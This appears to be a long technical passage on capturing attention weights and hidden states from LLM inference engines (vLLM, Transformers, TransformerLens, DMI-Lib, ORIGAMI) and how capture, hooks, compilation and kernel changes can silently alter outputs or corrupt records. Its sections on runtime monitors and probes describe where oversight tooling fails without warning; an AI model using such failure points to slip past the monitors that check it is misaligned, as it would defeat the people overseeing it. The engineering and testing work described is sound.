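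These differences probably wouldn't change the result of a study that only ranks attention heads. *FlashAttention with Statistics* compared the entropy of the weights, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention, with a 64-bit reference. In the worst test condition, the average error was 0.016 for weights stored in bf16 and 0.0000035 for a fused kernel that computed the entropy on the chip. But when the paper ranked heads by their average statistics, the ranking from the bf16 weights had a correlation of at least 0.998 with the reference. The experiment did not test whether reading these statistics changed a model's answers.

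### When the paths compute different functions

Some models modify the standard formula, and an attention implementation may leave the modification out. Gemma 2 limits its scores by soft-capping, which replaces each score s with

50 · tanh(s / 50)

The cap hardly changes small scores, with 5 becoming 4.98, but it reduces scores of 100 and 60 to 48.2 and 41.7, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 to 6.5. The second token's weight is then about 680 times smaller than the first's, whereas without the cap it would be e⁴⁰ times smaller, or practically zero.

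In 2024, Hugging Face's lysandre attributed most of users' problems with Gemma 2 to FlashAttention-2 or SDPA being on by default, and changed the default for the 27-billion-parameter model to eager attention (*Default attention to eager implementation*). The change doesn't include a measurement of how far off the outputs had been.

A user can still run into the problem. In the July 2026 code, Gemma 2 passes the cap to whichever attention function the user has selected, but the SDPA function ignores it and logs no warning. Some example code for the 27-billion-parameter model selects SDPA. Anyone who follows it and then switches to eager attention to read the weights turns soft-capping on. Eager attention is the faithful version of Gemma 2, so switching to it corrects the computation, but the recorded weights no longer match the run under study, which generated its text without the cap.

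FlashAttention can support soft-capping, since a kernel can cap each block of scores before updating m and ℓ. In llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, *llama* added soft-capping and turned FlashAttention off for Gemma 2. *CPU/CUDA* (JohannesGaessler, 2024) then built the cap into the FlashAttention kernel.

A learned attention sink raises the same issue. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, add a learned number to the softmax denominator, so a token's weights sum to less than 1. An implementation that leaves this number out makes all the weights too large.

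Masks are another source of differences. A mask determines which tokens a query may use. It hides later tokens and padding (filler that makes the prompts in a batch equally long), and in half of Gemma 2's layers it also hides everything outside a sliding window of 4,096 tokens. Transformers builds the mask in the form each implementation requires, so a mistake can affect only one of them. In Llama 4, the SDPA code converted a numeric mask to true and false values the wrong way round, so the model attended to the tokens it should have ignored. A 2025 change, *In Llama4 fix wrongly inverted causal attention mask when using SDPA implementation*, corrected this. Its description suggests that nobody had tested the SDPA version thoroughly.

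Researchers can introduce a mask error themselves while trying to capture attention weights. The Transformers library lets users register their own attention function, which can save the weights as the model computes them. Hugging Face warns that if the user doesn't also register a mask function under the same name, the library passes no mask. The effect depends on which function the user wraps. The SDPA function applies its own causal mask when it receives none, so it loses only the padding mask and the sliding window. Gemma 2's eager function adds a mask only if it receives one, so a wrapped copy without a mask would let every prompt token attend to the tokens after it, and the library may raise no error.

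Some differences affect only positions that the model's answer doesn't use. In *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user found that GPT-2's outputs had changed between transformers 4.41.0 and 4.42.0, but only at padded positions. Switching back to eager attention restored the earlier outputs. A probe that averages activations over the whole sequence, including padding, would still be affected by the change.

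A fault in Gemma 4 that did not involve capture gives an idea of how much larger such errors can be than rounding. In *Bug Report*, atbolsh padded a prompt containing an image by different amounts, using SDPA in bf16. At 12 of 13 padding lengths, the largest change in any logit was between 0.41 and 0.70, which is typical of rounding in this model. At the remaining length it was 40, and the most probable next token became an audio marker. The fault appears when the padded length is one more than a multiple of 32. Google staff reproduced it, but the cause is still unknown.

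We can't always tell a rounding difference from a change in the computation by size alone, because a missing soft-cap has little effect when all the scores are small. Running both implementations in fp32 helps, because it shrinks rounding differences by several orders of magnitude but leaves the effect of a missing cap or a wrong mask about the same.

### Computing the weights a second time

A program can leave the fast kernel in place and recompute only the weights it needs. *Your Model Already Knows (2026)* does this in a safety filter for robots controlled by a model that takes in camera images and produces movements. Hooks save the input of each attention module, and the filter recomputes only the weights between action tokens and image patches in a single layer. This adds one small matrix multiplication and a softmax, whereas switching FlashAttention off would make the robot too slow.

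Recomputing the attention weights doesn't feed anything back into the model, so the output can change only when the program captures the inputs for that computation. Capturing the queries and keys directly changed the bf16 output of Qwen3-0.6B. Yu and colleagues found that capturing the normalised vector that enters the attention layer left that model's output bitwise identical, and a program can compute the queries and keys from this vector. Capturing the queries and keys after the rotary embedding should also be safe in most engines, because the attention kernel already reads them from memory at that point.

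The recomputed attention weights may still differ from the ones the model used. A program that starts from the layer's input has to repeat the matrix multiplications, any normalisation, the rotary embedding, the scaling, the soft-cap and the mask. If it uses other kernels for these steps, it rounds differently, and if it omits a step that the model applies, it computes the wrong attention weights.

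A program can use the saved log-sum-exp to compute individual weights without repeating the whole softmax. *FlashAttention with Statistics* has a kernel that does this for positions known in advance, such as the previous token. The kernel runs after attention has finished and reads only the queries, keys and log-sum-exp, so it can't affect the attention output.

Other statistics in the same paper come from inside the attention pass. The kernel gets the entropy, for instance, by keeping one more running sum, of scores weighted by their exponentials, and subtracting the resulting average score from L. Computing the full set of statistics in every layer of Qwen3-8B added 16% to the running time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. It also requires replacing the usual attention kernel for the answer's tokens with a special one, which may round differently. Any difference in rounding is harmless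 in the paper's own application, where a separate model reads an answer that already exists. Computing the statistics on the model that writes the answer would mean changing that model's kernel, and the software can't yet compute them token by token during generation.

### FlashInspect

Blum and colleagues built FlashInspect for live servers, as part of the ORIGAMI system they presented in July 2026. FlashInspect is a version of FlashAttention that also returns every attention weight at or above a user-set threshold τ, along with its position.

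FlashInspect can't compute a key's final weight until it has processed every block, but it can rule out some keys earlier. A key's share of the running sum can only fall as more keys arrive, so if the share is below τ after the key's own block, the final weight will be too, and the kernel doesn't record the key. Otherwise, it saves the key's score and position as a candidate. When attention has finished and L is known, a second kernel computes the candidates' final weights and deletes those below τ.

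In the four-key example, with τ = 0.2, FlashInspect would drop key 1 at once and save key 2, whose share is 0.881 at that point. In the second block, it would save key 3 and drop key 4. The second kernel would then delete key 2, because its final weight, 0.112, is below τ, and return only key 3.

Because a token's weights add up to 1, at most 1/τ of them can reach the threshold. With τ = 0.01, a prompt of 16,384 tokens has at most 1.6 million such weights per head, compared with 268 million in the full matrix. There can be more candidates than this, since a key may pass early and fail later, so the kernel reserves space for 16 times the maximum number of weights. Each block can add at most 1/τ candidates for a query, so the space should run out only if scores keep rising over many blocks. If it does run out, the kernel marks the request's output as incomplete. Blum and colleagues never saw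 the space run out in their experiments.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with prompts of 16,000 tokens and answers of 2,000, FlashInspect reduced throughput by 5.2%, while recomputing the weights reduced it by 19.9%. The average time between tokens rose by 4.9% and 22.7% respectively. FlashInspect adds less overhead because it reuses scores that the attention kernel has to compute anyway. For the same reason, its record should be closer to what the model used than a recomputed one, though it omits the many small weights below the threshold.

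FlashInspect computes its output with the same formulas as FlashAttention, and its extra steps only read the scores. But the server switches to a different kernel when an application needs attention weights, and that kernel may add numbers in a different order. Blum and colleagues report that ORIGAMI's outputs match those of unmodified vLLM token for token when no application steers the model. They don't report a separate result for FlashInspect, and tokens can match even when the underlying values differ. Recomputing the attention weights from activations already in memory gives a stronger guarantee that the model's output is unchanged, because the model still runs its original attention kernel.

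## Hooks, compiled execution and errors in hook code

A hook is a Python function, and inference engines are fast partly because they avoid running Python while a model computes. Researchers often switch off the engine's optimisations to make a hook work, and doing so can replace kernels throughout the model, not only where the hook reads. Hook code can also contain mistakes that alter a tensor or record the wrong one.

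### What compilation and CUDA graphs do

In eager execution, Python launches kernels one at a time. A decode pass needs hundreds of small kernels, and the GPU often finishes one before Python has launched the next.

PyTorch's torch.compile reduces the number of kernels. It traces the model's Python code, collects the tensor operations into a graph and passes the graph to Inductor, which generates fused kernels. It also adds guards, which are quick checks that the conditions it assumed while tracing still hold. If a guard fails, PyTorch recompiles the code.

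A CUDA graph keeps the same kernels but removes most of the work of launching them. The engine runs the forward pass once while CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, records every kernel launch. The engine then replays the whole recording with one command. Each replay uses the same tensor shapes and memory addresses, so vLLM must record a separate graph for each batch size it covers. By default, vLLM uses both CUDA graphs and torch.compile, which can split a model at operations that a CUDA graph doesn't support.

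### What happens to a hook in compiled code

According to *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023), a guide still in the PyTorch 2.14 documentation, torch.compile at first ignored hooks. Now torch.compile traces a hook together with its module, as long as the user attaches the hook before compiling and does not change or remove it afterwards.

If the hook contains code that torch.compile can't trace, such as a call to a C library, it usually causes a graph break. PyTorch ends one compiled piece before the hook, runs the hook in ordinary Python, and starts a new compiled piece after it. The compiler can't fuse operations across the break, which can cause the same extra rounding as a capture point inside a fused kernel. On some common modules, such as convolutions, any hook causes a break. In *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user got hooks to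 work by excluding them from compilation. A reply suggested wrapping the C function as a custom PyTorch operator instead, which avoids the break.

By default, PyTorch doesn't check whether hooks have changed since compilation, because the checks would slow down every call. Compiled code therefore never runs a hook that a researcher attaches after compilation, and it keeps running one that the researcher has removed. PyTorch's *Skip nnmodule hook guards by default*, the change that introduced this behaviour, acknowledges that it leaves "silent correctness issues". PyTorch can warn about hooks that exist at compile time, but the change had no way to warn about hooks that a user attaches later. Setting `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` to `False` restores the checks.

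A hook that keeps running after its removal can invalidate a test of non-interference. Suppose a researcher compiles a model with a hook attached, records the logits, removes the hook and records the logits again. Both runs execute the hook, so the logits match even if the hook changes the computation.

CUDA graphs add a further complication, because Python doesn't run at all during a replay. Consider a hook that was present when the engine recorded the graph:

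```python
def hook(module, args, output):
    buffer.copy_(output)     # GPU operation: every replay repeats it
    steps.append("copied")   # Python: runs only during recording
```

The copy is a kernel, so it becomes part of the recording and refreshes `buffer` in every pass. The list `steps` stops growing once recording ends. If the hook had called `output.cpu()`, the recording would have failed with an error, because that call makes Python wait for the GPU to finish, which CUDA does not allow during recording.

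| Hook | Result |
|---|---|
| Attached before compiling, traceable | Runs as part of the compiled code and may change what the compiler fuses |
| Attached before compiling, not traceable | Causes a graph break, or an error if the engine requires a single graph |
| Attached after compiling | Never runs, by default |
| Removed after compiling | Keeps running, by default |
| Present while a CUDA graph is recorded | GPU operations repeat at each replay, Python code doesn't |
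| Attached after a CUDA graph is recorded | Doesn't run during replays |

A partial record is harder to spot than an empty one. Engines usually record CUDA graphs only up to a certain batch size, so with compilation off and CUDA graphs on, a hook could run during a long prefill and then not run in any decode pass.

### Running vLLM in eager mode

vLLM 0.13.0 does not allow graph breaks, because it requires torch.compile to capture the model's code as one full graph. The usual way to make hooks work is to start the engine with `--enforce-eager`, as the quick-start example for MindStudio's tensor-dumping tool does. vLLM Hook, IBM's plug-in for reading and steering activations, also supports ordinary PyTorch hooks, but these hooks run only in eager mode, according to *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

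People often describe this as disabling CUDA graphs, but the option also disables compilation. vLLM's debugging guide lists separate switches:

| Option | torch.compile | CUDA graphs |
|---|---|---|
| none | on | on |
| `-cc.cudagraph_mode=NONE` | on | off |
| `-cc.mode=0` | off | on |
| `--enforce-eager` | off | off |

Turning off only CUDA graphs should mainly affect speed, since a replay runs the same kernels that Python would otherwise launch. The exception is padding, because vLLM pads each batch to the next recorded size. If it has graphs for 4 and 8 tokens, it pads a batch of 5 to 8. Without graphs, the matrix multiplications may have 5 rows instead of 8, and the library may choose a different kernel for them.

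This switch alone doesn't help a researcher who attaches a hook after vLLM has started, because the compiled code still won't run the hook. The researcher also has to turn off compilation, which does change the kernels. vLLM has two implementations of operations such as RMSNorm (the normalisation in most current models) and the rotary embedding. One uses plain PyTorch operations, which Inductor can fuse, and the other is a hand-written kernel. With compilation on, vLLM normally uses the plain version, while `--enforce-eager` selects the hand-written one. In every layer, the two versions can round in different places and add numbers in a different order.

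The difference is occasionally much larger than rounding. In January 2026, ricky-chaoju (2026) traced incoherent and repetitive output on vLLM's CPU version to turning on eager mode. Eager mode selected hand-written kernels for several operations that lacked a proper CPU implementation, and those kernels gave wrong results in some cases. GPU users are less likely to encounter this because the kernels were made for GPUs. But someone who turned on eager mode on a CPU to attach a hook would have been studying a broken model, even though the hook itself didn't cause the fault.

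Recording activations in eager mode doesn't invalidate a study if the researcher also generates the text in eager mode, because both then come from the same computation. Problems arise when the researcher applies the results to a server that runs the compiled model, or compares activations from an eager run with answers from a compiled one.

Users who follow outdated instructions can also leave compilation on by mistake. DaoyuanLi2816 found that a troubleshooting page listed the environment variable `VLLM_TORCH_COMPILE_LEVEL` as a way to disable compilation, though the variable no longer existed in vLLM's code. vLLM ignored it without a warning and ran the compiled model.

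A large difference between an eager and a compiled run can come from random numbers rather than the kernels. In *Torch.compile _softmax in MultiheadAttention does not return same value as eager*, a PyTorch user reported that all 25,600 elements of an attention result differed, by up to 0.43. Someone who reproduced the problem turned off dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, and found only the expected small mismatches. Dropout is normally off when a model generates text, but sampling can also make the two runs differ if they draw different random numbers.

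### Returning a value from a hook

The `setdefault` lambda that returned an fp16 copy is one example of a hook that replaces the model's output by accident. A helper function that returns its result for convenience can do the same:

```python
def save(name, x):
    store[name] = x.clamp(-100, 100)   # keep outliers out of the plots
    return store[name]

for name, layer in layers:
    layer.register_forward_hook(lambda m, args, out: save(name, out))
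```

The next layer receives the clamped tensor. Unlike the fp16 copy, it keeps the original number format, so it causes no error even in a bf16 model. Many language models have a few residual-stream values in the hundreds or thousands, so clamping them can change the output substantially. A hook written as a normal function with no `return` statement avoids the problem.

The loop also wrongly saves every layer's output under the last layer's name, because Python looks up `name` when the hook runs, not when the loop creates the hook. The lambda should be `lambda m, args, out, n=name: save(n, out)`, which binds the name when the lambda is created. The sample code by Ko and colleagues does this. It also registers a lambda that returns another function's result, which is harmless only while that function returns `None`.

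### Editing a shared tensor in place

In PyTorch, two variables can refer to the same memory. `detach()` doesn't copy a tensor's numbers, so an edit to the detached tensor also changes the original. This hook subtracts the mean of each vector before saving it:

```python
def hook(module, args, output):
    x = output.detach().float()
    x -= x.mean(dim=-1, keepdim=True)   # edits x in place
    saved.append(x.cpu())
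```

In a bf16 model, this is safe because `float()` creates a new fp32 tensor. In an fp32 model there is nothing to convert, so `float()` returns the same tensor and the in-place subtraction changes the model's activations. Someone who repeats a bf16 experiment in fp32 to rule out rounding would introduce a new error. Writing `x = x - x.mean(dim=-1, keepdim=True)` creates a separate tensor, so it is safe in both formats.

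The architecture also affects whether the mistake changes the answer. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which already subtracts the mean before each attention and MLP block, so subtracting it from the residual stream earlier changes only the rounding. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so later layers receive different inputs. A hook that passed a test on GPT-2 could therefore change Llama's output.

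Editing a module's input in place can be just as harmful, because other parts of the model may still need that input. According to PyTorch's documentation, a forward hook that does this doesn't affect the module's own forward computation, which has already finished. But in the Transformers library's Llama code, the tensor that enters a layer's first normalisation is also the residual stream, to which the layer later adds the attention update, so a hook that edits the normalisation's input in place changes the residual stream.

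### Saving a reference to memory that changes later

The opposite mistake leaves the model's answer intact but spoils the record. If a hook saves a reference instead of a copy, the saved numbers change whenever the program reuses the memory. CUDA graphs make this easy to do, because their outputs always have the same address:

```python
for step in range(3):
    graph.replay()
    saved.append(static_output)            # wrong: one buffer, three references
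    # saved.append(static_output.clone())  # right: three separate copies
```

After three passes, all three entries in the first version contain the activations from the third pass. A plot of how the activations change from token to token would be flat.

A similar problem affects copies to the CPU. `output.to("cpu", non_blocking=True)` can return before the data has arrived, so a program that reads the result straight away may get old numbers. The program has to wait for the transfer to finish before it reads the result.

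### Mistaking a layer's output for the residual stream

In the Transformers library, a Llama layer outputs the residual stream. In vLLM, the same layer returns its MLP's update and the residual stream before that update as two separate tensors. vLLM postpones adding them so that one kernel can do the addition together with the next layer's normalisation. In vLLM, code that saves `output[0]` therefore records only the MLP's update.

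This can combine with the reference problem. In vLLM's 2025 releases, the hand-written kernel for this step, which eager mode selects, overwrites both of its inputs. It puts the normalised vector where the update was and the new sum where the old residual was. What a hook on layer 5 ends up with therefore depends on exactly what it saves:

| Saved by the hook on layer 5 | Contents after the forward pass |
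|---|---|
| `output[0]` | The normalised input of layer 6's attention |
| `output[0].clone()` | Layer 5's MLP update |
| `output[1]` | The residual stream after the last layer |
| `output[1].clone()` | The residual stream before layer 5's MLP update |
| `output[0] + output[1]` | The residual stream after layer 5 |

Most researchers want only the last row. All five tensors have the same shape and format, and the choice between them doesn't change the model's answer, so a wrong choice would neither raise an error nor show up in a comparison of outputs.

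The index `[0]` can also select the wrong data in the Transformers library. Older versions of its Llama layer returned a tuple whose first element was the residual stream. Newer versions return the tensor itself, so `output[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch and drops the others. With a single prompt, the only visible sign is a missing batch dimension.

vLLM has offered a built-in alternative for hidden states since version 0.18.0. It borrows machinery from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large model checks them. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had a way to pass those along. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, describes a dummy draft model that stores the hidden states in its own KV cache and computes nothing. A connector then writes them to disk.

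vLLM's feature for saving hidden states removes the need for hook code, but it saves only the prompt's hidden states, not those of generated tokens. Users also need to know that, according to vLLM's documentation, the states saved for the last layer don't include the model's final normalisation.

### Copying inside the graph with DMI-Lib

If the copy is a GPU operation, the engine can keep compilation and CUDA graphs on. DMI-Lib is built around this idea. For vLLM, it installs its capture points after the model loads and before vLLM records its CUDA graphs, so every replay includes the copies.

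Yu and colleagues designed their system to move the copied data to the CPU without pausing the model. Each capture point launches a kernel that copies the tensor into a ring buffer, a fixed block of GPU memory that the software fills from start to end and then reuses from the start. When the copy is complete, the kernel writes a short record with the data's position, length and a "ready" flag into a second ring buffer, which the CPU can read with little overhead. A CPU thread keeps checking for new records and transfers the data in batches while the GPU continues running the model.

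This design avoids two of the mistakes in hand-written hooks. The copy happens before later kernels can overwrite the tensor, and the "ready" flag stops the CPU from reading unfinished data. The data on the GPU isn't labeled with its request or layer. The CPU prepares a list of these labels before each pass and matches them to the data by order, so the labels are correct only if the list and the data stay in the same order.

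The link between the GPU and the CPU limits how much DMI-Lib can capture. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that the hidden states of four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 MB for an 8,000-token prompt. ProjectDMX, which develops DMI-Lib, reports in its post *Beyond Hidden States* that the library's full setting for vLLM captures about 13 times as much data per token on Qwen3-4B as vLLM's built-in feature, because it includes values such as queries, keys and MLP inputs. If the model produces data faster than the link can carry it, the ring fills up. DMI-Lib then either delays the next pass until there is room or stops recording some requests, depending on which option the user has chosen. To skip a request, the CPU changes a list that the copy kernel reads, so the recorded graph doesn't change.

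vLLM Hook has moved in the same direction. Version 1, released in November 2026, keeps CUDA graphs on by default. It reserves a fixed buffer for each layer and makes the copy part of the recorded graph.

### ORIGAMI's compiled reads

ORIGAMI, the system that includes FlashInspect, puts a whole monitoring program inside the CUDA graph. The developer uses a small Python-based language to specify which value to read, which layers to read it from, and which kernel to run on it. Before the server starts, ORIGAMI's compiler inserts the kernel calls into vLLM's model code, and vLLM records them along with the rest of the forward pass.

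A probe can then read an activation and compute its score on the GPU, so only the result, typically a few bytes per request, has to go to the CPU. DMI-Lib transfers the activations themselves, which is better for a researcher who wants to store them and decide later how to analyse them. ORIGAMI suits a monitor that developers have already designed.

Requests in the same batch often need different monitors. ORIGAMI keeps a table with one bit for each request-monitor pair, and each monitor's kernel reads the table to select the rows to process. Operators can also turn a monitor off for all requests, in which case ORIGAMI disables that monitor's kernels in the recorded graph within microseconds. Restarting vLLM without the monitor took Blum and colleagues 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds for larger models such as Qwen3-32B.

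### How much each method slows the model down

Yu and colleagues timed a single pass of Qwen3-1.7B in the Transformers library, with 64 prompts of 128 tokens each. The percentages show how much longer the pass took with capture than without it.

| Method | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| DMI-Lib with Python callbacks instead of its ring buffers | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| Transformers' built-in output of hidden states and logits | 106.2% | 11.3% |
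| PyTorch forward hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |

The second row best indicates how much overhead a Python callback adds by itself. Nearly all of that overhead came from slower computation, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the loss of CUDA graph replay, and only a few percent came from moving data. The built-in output hardly slowed the computation, but the model had to wait for each transfer to the CPU, which is large for a prefill and small for a decode pass.

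Longer tests on an H100 captured seven values per layer from Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, using 500 requests from each of two collections of chat conversations. DMI-Lib slowed the models by 3.6% on average, PyTorch hooks by 46.9% and NNsight, a popular research library for inspecting and editing activations, by 62.3%. When the tests captured only one hidden state per layer, plus the final normalisation and the logits, DMI-Lib slowed the models by 1.9% on average and NNsight by 39.1%.

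DMI-Lib becomes much slower when it has too much to transfer. In a prefill-only test that captured 325 values, including full attention weights, the run took roughly seven to eight times as long as without capture. PyTorch hooks were only slightly worse, at about nine times as long. When DMI-Lib stopped recording some requests, the overhead in one such test fell from 692% to 56%.

Yu and colleagues tested live serving with vLLM 0.17.0, capturing the hidden states of every layer. At one request per second, version 0 of vLLM Hook took 152 to 252 milliseconds to produce the first token, compared with 12 to 34 for plain vLLM, and each later token took five to eight times as long. This version copied data to the CPU synchronously and prevented CUDA graph replay. Version 1 keeps CUDA graphs on, and Ko and colleagues call its decoding overhead small. DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per token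 at up to 16 requests per second. For Llama-3.1-8B, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

Blum and colleagues tested ORIGAMI on vLLM 0.11.1 with A100 GPUs. ORIGAMI reduced throughput by an average of 1.84% across nine monitoring and steering methods and four models, with 512-token prompts and 128-token answers. They also ran a simple probe and a simple steering method on one or all layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In these tests, NNsight and TransformerLens, another research library, increased the average time between tokens by 154% to 494%, while ORIGAMI increased it by at most 5.6%.

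NNsight's overhead looks much larger here than in the DMI-Lib experiments, partly because the baselines differ. Blum and colleagues compared NNsight with vLLM running CUDA graphs, while Yu and colleagues compared it with the slower Transformers library. Each group was also testing its own tool against competitors. Still, both found that capturing a moderate amount of data inside the graph adds a few percent of overhead, and that Python-based capture adds far more.

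### Why a fast capture can still change the numbers

Extra rounding adds almost no time. Suppose a capture point splits a fused kernel in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers during a decode pass with 64 tokens. Each split writes and rereads 64 × 4,096 bf16 numbers, or about 1 MB of traffic. An H100 can move about 3.35 TB per second, so all 32 splits would add roughly 10 microseconds of memory traffic, or 0.14% of a 7-millisecond pass. They would also round more than 8 million numbers that would otherwise stay in fp32.

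DMI-Lib is fast, but capturing queries and keys with it changed the bf16 output of Qwen3-0.6B. A slow capture can also be harmless. A PyTorch hook that clones a tensor may double the running time of a model already in eager mode, while the model still uses exactly the same kernels and computes the same numbers.

Blum and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B ran slightly faster with some monitors than with none. They traced the speedup to the extra code and buffers, which shifted the alignment of data in memory. Mytkowicz and colleagues had found the same kind of effect in ordinary programs.

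The project page for IBM's *vLLM Hook* plug-in reports that an earlier version captured hidden states numerically equivalent to those from vLLM's built-in extraction. This is good evidence that both tools record the same values. But capture was on in both runs, so the agreement doesn't show that the model would have computed those values with capture off.

Turning a monitor off may not restore the original computation. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that some monitors unavoidably split fused kernels, and that ORIGAMI can't yet re-fuse them while the monitor is inactive, so the extra rounding could remain. When the team turned off six monitors in turn, throughput returned to that of unmodified vLLM, but a throughput measurement would be unlikely to detect a few split kernels. To find out whether such a monitor changes the model's output, a tester has to compare that output with the output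 of a server that never had the monitor installed.

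## Reading from a second copy of the model in another library

Researchers often can't attach hooks to the system that produced a text, because another company runs it or the hooks would slow it down for users. Instead, they load the same weights into another library and read the activations there. Some run the whole experiment in a re-implementation, a library with its own version of the model's code, such as older versions of TransformerLens. Others use replay, in which the server generates text as usual and the researchers later run the saved text through a second engine.

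Neither approach can affect the original system. But the activations come from different software, which may round differently, use other settings or contain mistakes.

### Folding normalisation into the next weight matrix

TransformerLens 1 and 2 load models through a class called HookedTransformer, which maps every architecture onto a single implementation. By default, it also rewrites the weights to make them easier to interpret.

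One of these changes concerns normalisation. A normalisation step rescales a vector to a standard size, giving x, and then multiplies each element by a learned gain g. The next operation multiplies the result by a weight matrix W. Element i of the final result is

[W(g ∗ x)]ᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(gⱼxⱼ) = Σⱼ (Wᵢⱼgⱼ)xⱼ = [(W diag(g))x]ᵢ

where ∗ multiplies two vectors element by element and diag(g) is a matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The middle step only moves the brackets within each product, which changes nothing in real arithmetic. TransformerLens can therefore compute W diag(g) once, when it loads the model, and leave the gains out of the normalisation. LayerNorm also adds a learned bias c after the gain. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the library multiplies c by W and adds the result to the next operation's own bias.

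Moving the brackets can change the result once a computer rounds each product. Take a single weight W = 1.375, with g = x = 1.0078125, all in bf16:

| | Original order | Folded |
|---|---|---|
| First product | g · x = 1.01568603515625 | W · g = 1.3857421875 |
| Rounded to bf16 | 1.015625 | 1.3828125 |
| Multiplied by the remaining number | 1.396484375 | 1.39361572265625 |
| Rounded to bf16 | 1.3984375 | 1.390625 |

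The two results are neighbouring bf16 numbers. A real matrix multiplication adds thousands of such products, and their errors partly cancel.

Folding introduces much less error in fp32, the default format in TransformerLens. If the published weights are in bf16, fp32 can usually store each folded weight exactly, because it has enough precision for the product of any two bf16 numbers. The results then differ only through later rounding. Folding in bf16 changes each weight by up to 0.4% for as long as the model stays loaded. TransformerLens logs a warning against this processing at reduced precision (*Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*).

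Folding also changes what a hook records. Between the normalisation and the next matrix, a hook records g ∗ x in the original model and x in the folded model. An element with a gain of 3 therefore differs by a factor of 3, even though the two models compute the same function. A probe trained on one version of this vector would need new weights to work on the other.

### Centring weights and moving biases

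LayerNorm subtracts the mean of its input, so adding the same number to every element of the residual stream has no effect on later layers. TransformerLens relies on this when it centres the weights that write to the residual stream, which removes the mean from everything they write. A residual vector of (5, 1, 3) becomes (2, −2, 0), and its length falls from 5.9 to 2.8. The model's predictions stay the same in exact arithmetic, but a study of residual-stream lengths would get different results. In models with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, centring would change the predictions too.

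The library also centres the unembedding, the matrix that produces the logits. This subtracts one number from all the logits at a position, which doesn't affect the probabilities. Finally, it moves the value bias b out of each attention head. Since a token's attention weights add up to 1,

Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(vⱼ + b) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼvⱼ + b

and the library can add b's contribution to the layer's output bias instead.

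These rewrites don't work for every architecture. In a June 2026 copy of the code, TransformerLens skips centring the unembedding when a model soft-caps its logits, because the cap's effect depends on the logits' absolute size. It also skips folding and weight centring for OLMo 2, which normalises in a different place. Moving the value bias would be wrong for gpt-oss, because its attention weights add up to less than 1.

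### Defaults that change the experiment

A researcher who loads a model in HookedTransformer without choosing a format gets fp32, while most servers use bf16. The fp32 copy is usually closer to exact mathematics, but it doesn't run the same computation that produced the server's answers.

HookedTransformer also adds a beginning-of-sequence token to text by default, even for some models that weren't trained with one. The stated reason is that attention heads often attend to the first position when they have nothing else to attend to. If the server didn't use this token, every later token in the research copy is shifted by one position and can attend to an extra token. If the saved text already includes the token, it may appear twice in the copy's input. Passing token numbers instead of text avoids both problems.

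Hardware can matter too. A comment in the library's code warns that PyTorch's backend for Apple GPUs may silently give incorrect results.

### Mistakes in reproducing an architecture

In the old design, any difference from the Hugging Face version was "a latent source of bugs", writes Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, the announcement of a redesign by the library's main maintainer. The current version still needs code that describes each architecture. A troubleshooting guide for people who write that code, TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, lists common mistakes:

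| Mistake | Typical symptom |
|---|---|
| Wrong base or scaling in the rotary embedding | Queries, keys and values are close, but the logits are off everywhere |
| Missing scaling of token embeddings, as in Gemma | The first layer's output is already wrong |
| Missing offset in the final RMSNorm | Values are off by a constant factor |
| Missing soft-cap on attention scores | Attention collapses onto a single token |
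| Wrong ε, the tiny constant that prevents division by zero in RMSNorm | Very small errors after normalisation |

The last mistake is easy to confuse with rounding error, so the guide recommends running both versions in a 64-bit format. Rounding differences should then shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while a difference caused by a bug should stay about the same size.

The guide also gives typical differences from Hugging Face for a single pass. In fp32, the largest difference is usually below 0.00005 with eager attention and below 0.0005 with SDPA. In bf16 with eager attention, the guide puts the noise floor at 0.01.

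The bf16 figure can't apply to every model. Two different bf16 logits between 16 and 32 differ by at least 0.125, because that is the spacing between bf16 numbers in that range. In the Gemma 4 tests that atbolsh reported, changing the padding alone usually moved some logit by 0.41 to 0.70.

### Wrapping the original code

NNsight runs Hugging Face's own model code and attaches to it, so it does not have to re-implement the model. The *nnterp* library (Dumas, 2025) builds on NNsight and gives corresponding parts of different architectures the same names.

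TransformerLens adopted a similar design in April 2026. Its new TransformerBridge wraps the Hugging Face code, leaves the weights unchanged and supports 48 architectures. Users who want the old folding and centring call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that this call changes the weights in place, that users have to reload the model to get the originals back, and that the logits will no longer match Hugging Face's.

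Wrapping still leaves the research code dependent on Hugging Face's internals. For example, Transformers 4.54 made `output[0]` select one prompt instead of the whole batch. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, and that nnterp's tests caught it on the first day.

When nnterp loads a model, it checks that the outputs have the expected shapes and that edits to activations affect the result. If the user has asked for attention weights, it also checks that they add up to 1. Dumas describes these as sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness. They wouldn't detect small numerical differences from an unwrapped model. Reading attention weights through nnterp still requires eager attention, so it can change which attention kernel runs.

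TransformerLens now tests each wrapped architecture's outputs against those of the underlying Hugging Face model. For the older re-implementation, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the errors in Mixtral's logits in half precision had a standard deviation of about 0.002.

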